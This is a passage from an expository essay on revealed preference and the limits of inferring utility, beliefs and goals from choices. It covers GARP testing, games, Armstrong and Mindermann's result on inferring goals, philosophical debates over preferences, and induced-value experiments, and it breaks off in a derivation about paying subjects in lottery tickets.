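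For example, a shopper who dislikes bananas never buys one, and neither does a shopper who likes them a little but not enough to pay the going price. An increasing utility function therefore fits both shoppers' choices. The same difficulty arises when the two goods are money for oneself and money for somebody else, as in some of the experiments on giving described later. If giving is costly, a person who resents the other's gains keeps everything, and so does a person who is indifferent to them.

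For a similar reason, choices from ordinary budgets, in which each unit of a good costs the same, cannot establish that a utility function is concave. Suppose one shopper's utility from *a* apples and *b* pears is *a* + *b*, while another's is *a*² + *b*², which makes the second prefer extremes to mixtures. Both spend all their money on whichever fruit is cheaper. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that the limitation comes from the shape of these budgets, and that other shapes make a preference for mixtures testable. For example, we could offer the two shoppers a choice between five of each fruit and eight apples. The first would take the mixture (a utility of 10 against 8) and the second would take the apples (64 against 50).

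Asking more questions helps, but it does not guarantee that the utility functions fitting the answers will approach the true one. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) examines when they must. Theorists often prove that a certain kind of preference has only one utility function of a given form, up to harmless changes of scale, and conclude that choices identify it. The paper shows that this uniqueness is not enough, because a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices without ever approaching the function that produced them.

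For many standard theories of choice under uncertainty, a person's utility function can provably be recovered from their choices between bets that pay money. The proof assumes that a person prefers one bet to another if it pays more whatever happens. This assumption is mild in most settings, but it is a form of non-satiation, so an observer who recovers a utility function this way has not tested whether the person wants more money.

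### How often random choices would pass

Passing GARP is weak evidence of utility maximisation if most ways of choosing would pass. In the example with two goods, suppose the shopper spends $10 each time but picks her basket at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. One third of each line consists of baskets she could also have afforded on the other occasion. She violates GARP only if both of her baskets fall in those thirds, which happens with probability 1/9. A shopper with no preferences would therefore pass 89 percent of the time.

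The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis, and here the power against random choice is only 11 percent. If the observer ran ten separate pairs like this and compared purchases only within each pair, a random shopper would still pass all ten about 31 percent of the time. If one budget line lay entirely inside the other, she could not fail, because with the smaller budget she could never afford the basket she chose from the larger one. A good test therefore needs many budget lines that cross.

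Tests of behaviour in games face the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (Namvar Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy, 2015) describes tests for Nash equilibrium as very weak. It instead tests for equilibrium in a narrower class of games, which rules out more patterns of behaviour. It also adjusts the conditions players face during the test, so that players who are not maximising anything are less likely to pass.

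### Choices in games

*The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) considers an observer who sees which strategies two players choose from different sets of options, but does not know their utilities. If every outcome has a utility of zero for both players, then every combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, just as a constant utility function fits every list of purchases. The paper therefore requires each observed outcome to be a strict equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by switching strategies.

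Some observations then become impossible to explain. Suppose Row plays Up and Column plays Left when each has two strategies, but Row plays Down when Column has only Left. The first observation requires Row to prefer Up to Down when Column plays Left, and the second requires the opposite preference.

Other observations rule out very little. Suppose any two menus are either nested or separate, the observer sees one outcome for each menu, and the players stick with an outcome whenever a smaller menu still contains it. Barman and colleagues prove that a *zero-sum* game, in which one player gains whatever utility the other loses, then fits the data, so the data cannot refute the hypothesis that the players' interests are completely opposed.

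If Row and Column both defect in the dollar dilemma, their choices fit a zero-sum game in which each player cares only about the difference between their winnings. In that game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good, and defecting is still strictly dominant.

Even if Row reveals her best response to everything Column might do, part of her ranking of outcomes stays hidden. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, illustrate this with a coordination game, and the same reasoning applies to the stag hunt. A hunter's choices can show that she prefers the deer if the other hunter goes for it and the hare if he does not, but they cannot show that she prefers both hunting the deer to both hunting hares, because she does not choose what he does. This also follows from Tewolde's result that adding a constant to a player's utility for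 each of the other player's strategies does not change her best responses. If we add a large enough constant to the hunter's utility whenever the other hunter goes for the hare, she acts in exactly the same way but prefers both hunting hares.

### Beliefs and utilities in the same bet

A person's choice under uncertainty depends on what she thinks will happen as well as on what she wants. Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $20 if it stays dry. Let *p* be her probability of rain, and let *v* and *w* be the value to her of a dollar in the rain and in the dry. If her utility rises linearly with money in each case, her indifference means that

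*p* × *v* × 10 = (1 − *p*) × *w* × 20.

One solution is that she thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 and values money equally in both cases. Another is that she thinks the chance is 1/2 and values a dollar twice as much in the rain, perhaps because she works outdoors and loses a day's pay. A chance of 1/3 also works if a dollar is worth four times as much to her in the rain.

Further bets on the weather cannot show which of these explanations is correct. The utility of a bet depends on *p* only through the products *pv* and (1 − *p*)*w*, and their ratio is 2 to 1 in all three cases. The three people would therefore rank all bets on rain in the same order.

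Some methods of eliciting beliefs appear to avoid this problem. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes one in which a person names a number *q* between 0 and 1, and the experimenter then draws a random number *r*. If *r* < *q*, she wins $1 with probability 1 − *r* if the event happens. Otherwise, she wins $1 with probability *r* if it does not happen. If she thinks the event has probability *p*, the first bet gives her a better chance of winning when *p*(1 − *r*) > (1 − *p*)*r*, which simplifies to *p* > *r*. She therefore does best by naming *p*.

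But this assumes that winning a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. If she thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and values a dollar twice as much in the rain, the best number for her to name is 2/3. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this limitation with the example of an investor who will be poorer if the stock market falls, so her bets on the market partly reflect when she would most need the money. Chambers and colleagues also assume that money is worth the same in every state to separate beliefs from values when they recover utility functions under expected utility.

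In a game, the uncertain event is often what the other player does. The risk-averse stag hunter described earlier, who goes for the hare despite a 60 percent chance that the other would join her, acts just like a risk-neutral hunter who puts the chance at 40 percent. A player might also value a dollar less when she gets it at the expense of someone who cooperated. If we assume that she values money the same in every outcome, we will mistakenly attribute the effect of any such difference to her beliefs.

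### Allowing for mistakes

All the inferences so far assume that people choose what they most prefer given their beliefs. But people make mistakes when they choose, and some of these mistakes are systematic. Dembo proposes a way to measure random errors in choices, and observes that methods for estimating preferences from noisy choices always make further assumptions about those preferences.

Kőszegi and Rabin propose a way to infer a person's preferences when her beliefs may be mistaken. The first step is to find bets where her preferences are obvious, so that her choices reveal her beliefs. The second is to compare those beliefs with the actual probabilities. If they differ, the third step is to look for a theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and to use that theory to work out her preferences where they are less obvious.

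*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) gives a numerical example. After a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, a woman turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails in favor of one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse and accepts a smaller total to bet on heads. When she has seen no flips, she takes the bets with the larger total. If her enjoyment of money does not depend on how the coin lands, she must believe in the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

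Suppose that after three heads she also prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct would be puzzled, since she reverses this choice after three tails and prefers the five-fruit bets when she has seen no flips. But if we know that she mistakenly thinks tails is due, we can conclude that she likes oranges more than apples and is accepting less fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of getting oranges.

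One limitation of the procedure is that it relies on assumptions that choices cannot confirm. A woman who enjoyed betting on tails after heads, and on heads after tails, would make the same choices as someone who believed the gambler's fallacy, but without any mistaken belief. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a rational model can always reproduce the predictions of a theory of mistakes. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is more plausible and applies to more situations. They also assume that the bettor prefers more money to less, so the procedure cannot test non-satiation either.

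The second limitation is that several kinds of mistake may explain the same behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose to do so now, but asks for them during labour. She may have underestimated how painful labour would be, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along but lacked the self-control to go through with it, which would make her earlier choice the better guide.

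Even when people make no mistakes, their choices may also fail to reveal which options they would prefer to have. Someone who always shares money when she can may be glad of the opportunity, or she may share only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier with the same money and no chance to share it. Letting her choose whether to have the option may not settle the question, because she may feel guilty about giving up an option she could have kept.

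### Separating goals from competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the problem in its most general form. Their paper belongs to a branch of machine learning that tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows a person's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so collecting more observations cannot help.

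They describe the person by her goal *R* and her *planner p*, neither of which anyone can observe. The goal assigns a number to each action in each situation. They call it a reward function, although it doesn't represent rewards that anyone gives her. The planner turns any goal into a policy and includes all her skills and biases. A pair of planner and goal explains her behaviour if *p*(*R*) is the policy that the observer sees.

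Their first result is that every goal is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: for any goal, choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the goal is. They also construct three artificial explanations that work for any behaviour:

- She has no goal, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- Her goal is to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she always takes the action that scores highest.
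- Her goal is to avoid doing exactly what she does in each situation, and she always takes the action that scores lowest.

We can turn any explanation of an agent's choices into its opposite by reversing both the agent's goal and her competence at pursuing it. A fully competent maximiser of *R* behaves like a perfect minimiser of −*R*, since the action with the lowest value of −*R* is the one with the highest value of *R*. If Row defects in the dollar dilemma, she may want money and be good at getting it, or she may want as little money as possible and be so bad at pursuing that goal that she always picks the worse action for it.

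Rubinstein and Salant give a similar example of a man who always chooses whatever makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them, but it ranks everything in the opposite order to his desires, and a consistency test cannot detect this.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these alternatives, although they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Any such program can also generate the person's policy by applying the planner to the goal, so the shortest description of the policy cannot be much longer than the shortest explanation. Adding a few short instructions to that description turns it into any of the three alternatives, so they are always among the simplest explanations.

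Reversing an explanation of a person's behaviour adds only two minus signs, so simplicity gives no serious reason to prefer the person's real goal to its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann further argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the artificial ones. It would have to specify how strong each of a person's biases is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle questions about rationality that people disagree on and may change their minds about. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples rather than a proof. Even if it is false, simplicity still fails to separate a goal from its opposite.

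The results depend on the programming language, because in a language designed for the purpose, the correct explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations they use are short, and they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude the three artificial explanations, but they expect that others would remain possible.

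### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and infer that people already share some of them, since we constantly judge each other's aims and errors and often agree.

Machine learning researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones and rarely make serious mistakes. Chambers and colleagues use a weaker version, which requires only that a person choosing between two options picks the one they prefer more than half the time, by some minimum margin. Either assumption rules out the perfect minimiser. But if someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will take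 it for a preference.

Kőszegi and Rabin instead assume that people judge correctly in particular circumstances. For instance, a hungry person may misjudge how much she will enjoy food when she is full, but she knows how much she would enjoy it now. We can compare what food is worth to her when she is hungry and when she is full by asking in each state how much of her retirement savings she would give up for it, assuming that the savings are worth the same to her in both.

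Another approach is to look at how a person makes her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the two cards he needs. These goals are opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action.

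If we could inspect the procedure Alice follows, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with clearly labelled variables. In practice, we would probably watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she then calls only with the better hand, most people would conclude that she wants the money, because they assume that she can tell which hand wins and acts accordingly.

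## Whether utility is a summary of choices or a state of mind

People who conclude that Alice called because she wants the money treat her wanting as a state of mind that exists before she acts and helps cause the action. For many economists, however, a utility function is a compact description of a person's choices and implies nothing about what goes on in her head. But if Alice's utility function only describes her choices, it is hard to see how it could also explain them.

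### The circularity argument

Suppose Row cooperates in the dollar dilemma, and an observer wants to know why. The observer might reason as follows:

1. Row cooperated when she could have defected.
2. People choose whatever gives them the most utility, so cooperating must have given Row more utility than defecting.
3. If Row's utility is her own money plus 0.6 times Column's, cooperating does give her more utility, so this is her utility function.
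4. Row cooperated because, with this utility function, cooperating gave her more utility.

The last step explains Row's choice by her utility function, but the observer's only evidence for that function is the choice itself. If Row had defected, the same reasoning would have led to a different function, such as one that counts only her own money, and to an equally convincing explanation.

This procedure cannot test the monotonic link between payoff and utility, because the observer uses the same choice both to infer the link and to test it. If Row defects, the observer can pick a function that satisfies the link, but a function that measures how far ahead of Column she ends up fits just as well. If she cooperates, the observer can pick a function that violates the link, or keep the link and conclude that she made a mistake.

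The problem is less severe when the observer has many choices to fit. For example, a shopper's purchases can violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), in which case no increasing utility function fits them. But passing such a test shows only that she chooses consistently, which she could do in pursuit of almost any goal.

### Predicting choices that played no part in the fit

An observer can avoid circular reasoning by choosing a form for the utility function in advance, fitting it to some choices and then using it to predict others.

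Suppose the observer assumes that Row's utility is her own money plus *a* times a stranger's. Row gives up $1 so that the stranger gets $2, which implies *a* is at least ½. She then refuses to give up $1 so that the stranger gets $1.50, which implies *a* is at most ⅔. The observer can predict that she will give up $3 so that the stranger gets $8, since that requires only that *a* is above ⅜. The observer can also predict that she will refuse to give up $3 so that the stranger gets $4, since that would require *a* to be at least ¾. If either prediction fails, no value of *a* fits all her choices. The observer then has to reject the assumed form, or suppose that Row made a mistake or that her preferences changed.

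The prediction depends on the observer fixing the form of the utility function beforehand. If the observer could assign a separate number to every outcome, Row's first two choices would imply nothing about the next two. An observer who could add a new term to the function after every choice it failed to predict could never be proved wrong.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes this as economists' usual method today. They define a family of utility functions with a few adjustable parameters, estimate those parameters from observed choices, and use the result to predict other choices. In the example, the monotonic link is the special case where *a* is 0. We could test it by comparing how well the function predicts new choices with *a* fixed at 0 and with *a* free to vary. Some of the new choices would have to be ones where the stranger's money matters, because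 otherwise both versions would make the same predictions.

### Binmore's definition of utility

The game theorist Ken Binmore agrees that utility cannot explain the choices it summarises, but he does not see this as a defect. Lehtinen (2011) examines his position in detail in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*.

According to Binmore, a theorist fills in a table of utilities by asking what the players would choose. If Row would defect knowing that Column had cooperated, the theorist gives her a higher number for defecting alone than for mutual cooperation. If she would also defect knowing that Column had defected, the theorist gives her a higher number for mutual defection than for cooperating alone.

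These numbers only record her answers. The theorist assigns defecting a higher utility because Row would defect. Saying that she would defect *because* defecting has a higher utility reverses the explanation, a mistake Binmore calls the "causal utility fallacy".

He concludes that defection in a true prisoner's dilemma, meaning one whose table lists utilities, follows from the definition of utility. Row would defect whether she learned that Column had cooperated or that Column had defected, so if she is consistent she will also defect without knowing which. If she cooperates, the numbers in the table were wrong and she was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

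The argument does not apply to the dollar dilemma, whose table lists payoffs. If Row would cooperate after learning that Column had cooperated, then by Binmore's definition she prefers $2 each to $3 for herself and nothing for Column.

Binmore has to rely on evidence to decide whether people want only money. He reports that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments, and that their behaviour changes markedly with experience. A utility function that includes concern for others might fit their early choices, but he argues that it would fail to predict their later ones. He thinks it at least as plausible that beginners unconsciously follow a social norm suited to repeated dealings, and he suggests that they simply maximise money once they have learned the game.

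Binmore applies the right kind of test here, since he asks whether a function fitted to some choices predicts others. But Lehtinen points out that explaining choices by an unconscious norm is just as much a psychological hypothesis as explaining them by a concern for others. He grants that the claim that people learn to maximise money is less directly psychological, but says it must still rest on psychological facts or theories. Defining utility by choice gives no reason to prefer any of these hypotheses.

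### Outcomes that players never choose between

Lehtinen accepts that utility is not a reason for acting and that rational players defect in a true prisoner's dilemma. But he denies that people's choices in a game can define their utilities in that game. One reason is that an observer sees only the outcomes the players reach. The other is that the rules never let a player choose directly among all the outcomes.

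He illustrates this with a game in which the first player goes left or right and the second player, having seen this, picks one of two outcomes:

| First player's move | Second player's pick | First player's utility | Second player's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 2 | 4 |
| Left | D | 0 | 3 |
| Right | B | 3 | 2 |
| Right | C | 0 | 3 |

If the first player goes right, the second will pick C, which leaves the first with 0. If the first goes left, the second will pick A, which gives the first 2. The first player therefore goes left, and the outcome is A. An observer who defined preference by choice would wrongly conclude that the first player prefers A to B, when B is the first player's favourite outcome. The second player never gets to choose between A and B.

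Similarly, Row cannot choose between $3 and $2 in the dollar dilemma. She chooses between two buttons without knowing what Column will do. Binmore asks what she would do if she knew Column's choice, but that is a different game, and he insists that theorists should not alter a game while analysing it. Lehtinen adds that if such questions were allowed, we could also ask whether Row would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection. She would, but this does not show that she will cooperate.

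Lehtinen bases the case for defection on expected utility instead. In a true prisoner's dilemma, like that of the selfish Row described earlier, defecting has the higher expected utility whatever Row thinks Column will do. Row will therefore defect if she is rational, but her rationality is an assumption, and an irrational player could still cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore does not apply his argument from definition everywhere. In games where players move in turn, theorists often use *backward induction*, working out the best final move and then reasoning back to the first. Binmore objects that if theorists could fill in the utilities after seeing the play, any behaviour in a finite game of this kind would be compatible with backward induction. Lehtinen asks why this circularity argument should count against backward induction but not against defining players' utilities so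 that they must defect.

Lehtinen finds one version of Binmore's position acceptable. In it, the numbers represent what players *would* choose if someone offered them the outcomes directly. An experimenter could make some of these offers, but an outcome may not be worth the same to a player outside the game. If Row dislikes taking $3 at the expense of someone who cooperated with her, a choice between sums of money will not reveal that dislike.

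Other outcomes cannot be offered to a person as options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Darcy, who must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. If he proposes, she can accept or refuse. A game theorist needs to know which answer Darcy prefers, but Darcy cannot reveal this by choosing between them, because the choice is Elizabeth's. Similarly, people vote according to who they want to win, but no single voter chooses the winner.

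### Beliefs and the description of options

Hausman also argues that preferences cannot be choices, because what people choose depends on what they believe as well as what they prefer. In an example Beck uses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. If choosing something were the same as preferring it, Sam would prefer wasabi, and we would expect him to eat another spoonful. We avoid this mistake only because we know what he believed. The earlier example of bets on rain showed that choices may be unable to separate beliefs from values, while Hausman's more basic point is that the two are different.

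The economist Amartya Sen raises a related problem with the example of a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing from a bowl of one. If we describe her options as "an apple" and "no apple", her choices are inconsistent. Binmore replies that this is a bad description of her options. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so they are different outcomes, and she can consistently like one and dislike the other.

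This reply makes sense, but Lehtinen notes that we can make any choices consistent if we can always redescribe the options. To know which redescription is right, we have to know something about etiquette and how much the guest cares about it, which we cannot learn from her choices alone.

Choices can also mislead us about what a person likes even when they look consistent. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk but drinks two glasses when he visits people who would be offended if he refused. On a later visit he can manage only one. If we record only whether he drank milk, his choices are consistent and suggest that he likes it.

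### Defences of the behavioural view

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that economists are right to treat preferences as patterns in what people choose or would choose. People act from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or long deliberation, and researchers have also applied the theory of choice to rats and pigeons. The theory can apply to all of these cases if preferences are only patterns of choice, whereas treating preferences as mental states would limit it to cases where the right mental states are present.

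She also doubts that people have the mental states the theory would require. In one of her examples, which Beck discusses, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A preference for coffee over tea does not fit both mornings, so the theory needs more detailed options, such as "coffee on a morning with no important meeting". But on the first morning the woman probably just wanted coffee and did not think about meetings.

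Hausman answers that observed choices are no more detailed than conscious wishes, since all we see is that a woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next. The detailed options are an idealisation on either view. Beck replies that a preference need not be conscious. According to *functionalism*, a mental state is whatever plays a particular causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Her preference could therefore be whatever leads her to choose coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings. Different processes can play the same role in different people, so functionalists can apply the theory widely too.

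In *Preferences*, Guala (2019) rejects both the behavioural and the mental interpretation. He argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different underlying causes can produce the same disposition. Hausman grants that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this sense, and now limits his own account to human beings.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes a "limited mentalism", under which economists must describe a person's options in a way that fits her beliefs. Sam's choice then shows a preference for what he took to be avocado cream. Thoma would also include in the description any feature of the situation that affects what the person chooses when she believes it is present. The person's preferences are still only patterns in her choices among the options described this way.

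Beck objects that a feature affects people's choices only because they care about it. An economist who finds out which features to include is therefore learning about their motives, even without calling them that. If so, the two approaches differ little in practice, because both require the same information.

Critics also object that if a preference is a pattern of choices, it cannot explain those choices by causing them, because nothing causes itself. *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* (2019) argues that revealed preference theorists should adopt a different view of explanation, in which we explain events by showing how they fit into a few general patterns. On this view, a preference could be informative about a large set of choices. The view does not help the observer who fitted a function to Row's single choice, because one choice barely forms a pattern.

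Some defenders suggest instead that one choice can cause another. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a coin flip that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. Beck imagines interfering with the first choice alone, perhaps by nudging her hand so that she picks up the tea. She would presumably still choose the coin flip for coffee, because whatever made her want coffee would not have changed. The two choices go together because they have a common cause.

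Hausman argues that preferences cannot be limited to actual choices, because someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast may still prefer toast. If her preference is instead what she *would* choose, we cannot observe it directly. He adds that a disposition to choose toast if she believed she had the choice is already a mental preference.

Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, defends the methods of mainstream microeconomics by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who takes this stance can attribute preferences to a person without first identifying a process in her brain.

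### What the dispute means for testing

Much of this dispute does not affect how we would test the monotonic link. Suppose we see the coffee drinker only on quiet mornings and fit a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. Beck points out that this function correctly summarises the choices we have seen but misrepresents the process that produces them. The function is also wrong under Thoma's definition, which includes what she would choose before an important meeting. On either view, we could discover the error by watching her before such a meeting.

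After Row defects, we could test whether she cares only about her own money by offering her choices that change Column's money but not hers. Economists would have the same reason to make these offers whether they think utility is a summary of choices or a state of mind, and either way they would have to make assumptions about what she believes.

The two sides may disagree about whether to consider evidence other than choices. Beck separates the claim that preferences are patterns of choice from the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence. He rejects both, but accepts that economists' tools for fitting utility functions remain useful alongside other evidence. *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) compares preferences to electrons, which scientists take to be real although they cannot observe them. On that view, people's reports about themselves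 and measurements of their brains can both be evidence of their preferences.

Beck takes an example from Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to take place but thinks nobody else will contribute. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would not contribute even if everyone else did. Tony regrets that there will be no fair. If his regret counts as evidence of what he wants, we can already distinguish his preferences from Vince's. If only choices count, we have to wait until the neighbours start contributing and see whether Tony joins them.

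In other cases, waiting for more choices would not help. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a man would rather be happy but always picks what makes him least happy, so no further choice will reveal what he wants. His complaints about his life might be evidence against a utility function that ranks his misery highest if utility represents what he wants, but not if it only summarises his choices.

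## Experiments that pay players so that utility follows payoff

An experimenter can give people something new to want instead of trying to discover what they already want. Suppose she runs a market in tokens and promises to buy them back at prices she has chosen. Nobody wanted the tokens beforehand, so any value a subject places on them should come from her promise. The economist Vernon Smith set out this idea, which economists call *induced value*, in *Experimental economics* (1976).

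### How payment can replace an unknown utility function

A buyer in such an experiment gets a list of what the experimenter will pay her for each unit she acquires. Let *R*(*q*) be the total for *q* units, and suppose each further unit adds less than the one before. If she buys *q* units at a price of *p* each, she keeps *R*(*q*) − *pq*. Her utility is *U*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*), where *U* is some increasing function that the experimenter does not know. At the quantity she likes best, a small change in *q* makes no difference to her utility, so

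*U*′(*R*(*q*) − *pq*) × [*R*′(*q*) − *p*] = 0.

Since more money always raises her utility, *U*′ is positive, so the other factor must be zero. She therefore buys until *R*′(*q*) = *p*, where one more unit would bring in exactly what it costs, and this condition does not contain the unknown function *U*.

In practice, buyers buy whole units. Suppose the experimenter pays a buyer $5 for her first unit, $4 for her second and $3 for her third, and the market price is $3.50. She earns $1.50 if she buys one unit, $2 if she buys two and $1.50 if she buys three. Anyone who wants more money for herself buys two, whether her utility equals the amount of money, its square root or its square.

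Sellers get a list of costs instead, and keep the difference between the price and the cost of each unit they sell. If a buyer whose unit is worth $5 pays $3.75 to a seller whose unit costs $3, the experimenter pays the buyer $1.25 and the seller 75 cents. By adding up everyone's lists, she can calculate the price at which supply equals demand and the most money the traders could earn in total, then compare these figures with the results. Cox and Sadiraj (2018), in *Incentives*, report that traders typically capture close to 100 percent of the possible gains within a few repetitions of a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and anyone may accept.

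The method also works when the payment depends on two things. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), Smith considers a subject who keeps *y* units of a private good while her group agrees on *X* units of a public one, and who receives *V*(*y*, *X*) dollars. The rate at which she would give up the private good for the public one is

(*U*′ × ∂*V*/∂*X*) / (*U*′ × ∂*V*/∂*y*) = (∂*V*/∂*X*) / (∂*V*/∂*y*),

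and *U* drops out again. The experimenter can therefore calculate the best outcome for the group and see how close different voting or bidding rules come to it.

Smith calls the assumption behind these results non-satiation, but he needs more than non-satiation as used so far. His condition concerns an "autonomous" person who can choose without cost. A buyer who prefers more money to less, all else equal, might still buy the third unit at $3.50 and lose 50 cents on it because she would like the seller to earn something. The derivation therefore requires the monotonic link to hold, at least during the experiment. A subject who buys two units does what the experimenter expected, but the experimenter assumed the link when she worked out what to expect.

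### Conditions for inducing value

Smith published a fuller list of conditions, or *precepts*, in 1982 in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*. Besides non-satiation, it includes three that he credited to the economist Louis Wilde:

- **Saliency:** the reward depends on what the subject does, in a way she understands. A fee for turning up is not salient, because she gets it whatever she does.
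- **Dominance:** the reward is large enough to outweigh any other costs or benefits that her choices have for her.
- **Privacy:** each subject knows only her own payoffs.

Healy explains in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* that privacy is meant to make subjects maximise their own rewards. In 1976, Smith described three ways control over value can fail, and the later precepts are largely remedies for them.

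One is that trading takes effort. Smith notes that a subject may find it tiring to follow other people's bids and make her own, and so may skip the least profitable trades. If the price in the earlier example were $2.98, a buyer would earn only 2 cents on her third unit and might not think it worth making a bid. Experimenters therefore usually pay subjects a small commission for each trade.

We can express the nuisance of a trade as a cost of *e* dollars. The buyer then stops at *R*′(*q*) = *p* + *e* and buys too little. With a commission of *c*, she stops at *R*′(*q*) + *c* = *p* + *e*, so the commission restores the predicted quantity if *c* is about as large as *e*. But nobody observes *e*. Smith accepts that the experimenter controls only the gross value of a trade and calls this a "principle of indeterminacy", though he thinks simple precautions make the problem manageable in many experiments.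 In some of the markets he describes, his precaution was to pay 5 cents per trade.

Subjects may also enjoy the game itself. If they enjoy making a larger profit, this leads them to the same choices as the money does, but enjoying something else, such as winning an auction at any price, can lead them to different choices. Smith also warns that when subjects only pretend that their profits are real, the results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the subjects and the difficulty of the task.

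The remaining difficulty is that subjects may care what others earn. In *Method in Experiment* (2002), Smith mentions eight experiments that compared traders who knew only their own values or costs with traders who knew everyone's. Full information slowed the approach to the predicted price.

Cox and Sadiraj use an extreme market to show why information might matter. Every unit has the same value to buyers and the same lower cost to sellers, but one side of the market has more units than the other. In theory, competition then gives the whole gain from trade to the side with fewer units. Traders who know only their own values or costs cannot tell how unequal the split is. When the experimenter publishes all the values and costs, prices approach the prediction less readily. To Cox and Sadiraj, this seems to reflect traders' concern with each other's earnings.

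Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel tested a similar explanation in the early 1960s with experiments on competing firms. Subjects' behaviour varied more when they knew each other's profits. Fouraker and Siegel thought some were maximising their own profit, some the joint profit, and some their lead over the other firm. In the earlier example of two firms with no production costs, each firm would produce 4 units under the first goal, 3 under the second and 6 under the third. To check that such goals could produce the patterns they saw, they paid some pairs a bonus if their joint profit was high enough, and in other pairs paid a bonus to whoever earned more. As expected, the first bonus produced cooperative outcomes and the second fiercely competitive ones. Subjects who did not know each other's profits behaved like ordinary profit maximisers.

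The experiment shows that these motives would be enough to explain the variation, but not that subjects had them without the bonuses. Smith notes that two players cannot deliberately coordinate on a cooperative outcome if neither knows what the other would earn from it, so full information may also affect selfish players who meet repeatedly.

Keeping payoffs private withholds the information that a generous or envious person would need to act on her concern, but it does not make her selfish. Good predictions in private markets are therefore not evidence that the same people would ignore each other's payoffs if they could see them. Smith defends privacy as realistic, because traders in ordinary markets rarely know what a deal is worth to the other side. But many games cannot be private, because each player needs to know the others' payoffs to predict what the others will do.

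### Paying in lottery tickets

In the derivation of induced value, the buyer knew what each purchase would earn her. A player who is unsure what others will do faces a gamble, so the curvature of her utility function matters again. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf dealt with this in a 1979 experiment by paying subjects in chances to win a prize, an idea the statistician Cedric Smith had suggested in 1961.

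Suppose each ticket gives a 1 percent chance of winning $20, and a subject who does not win gets nothing. With *t* tickets, her expected utility is

(*t*/100) × *U*(20) + (1 − *t*/100) × *U*(0) = *U*(0) + (*t*/100) × [*U*(20) − *U*(0)].

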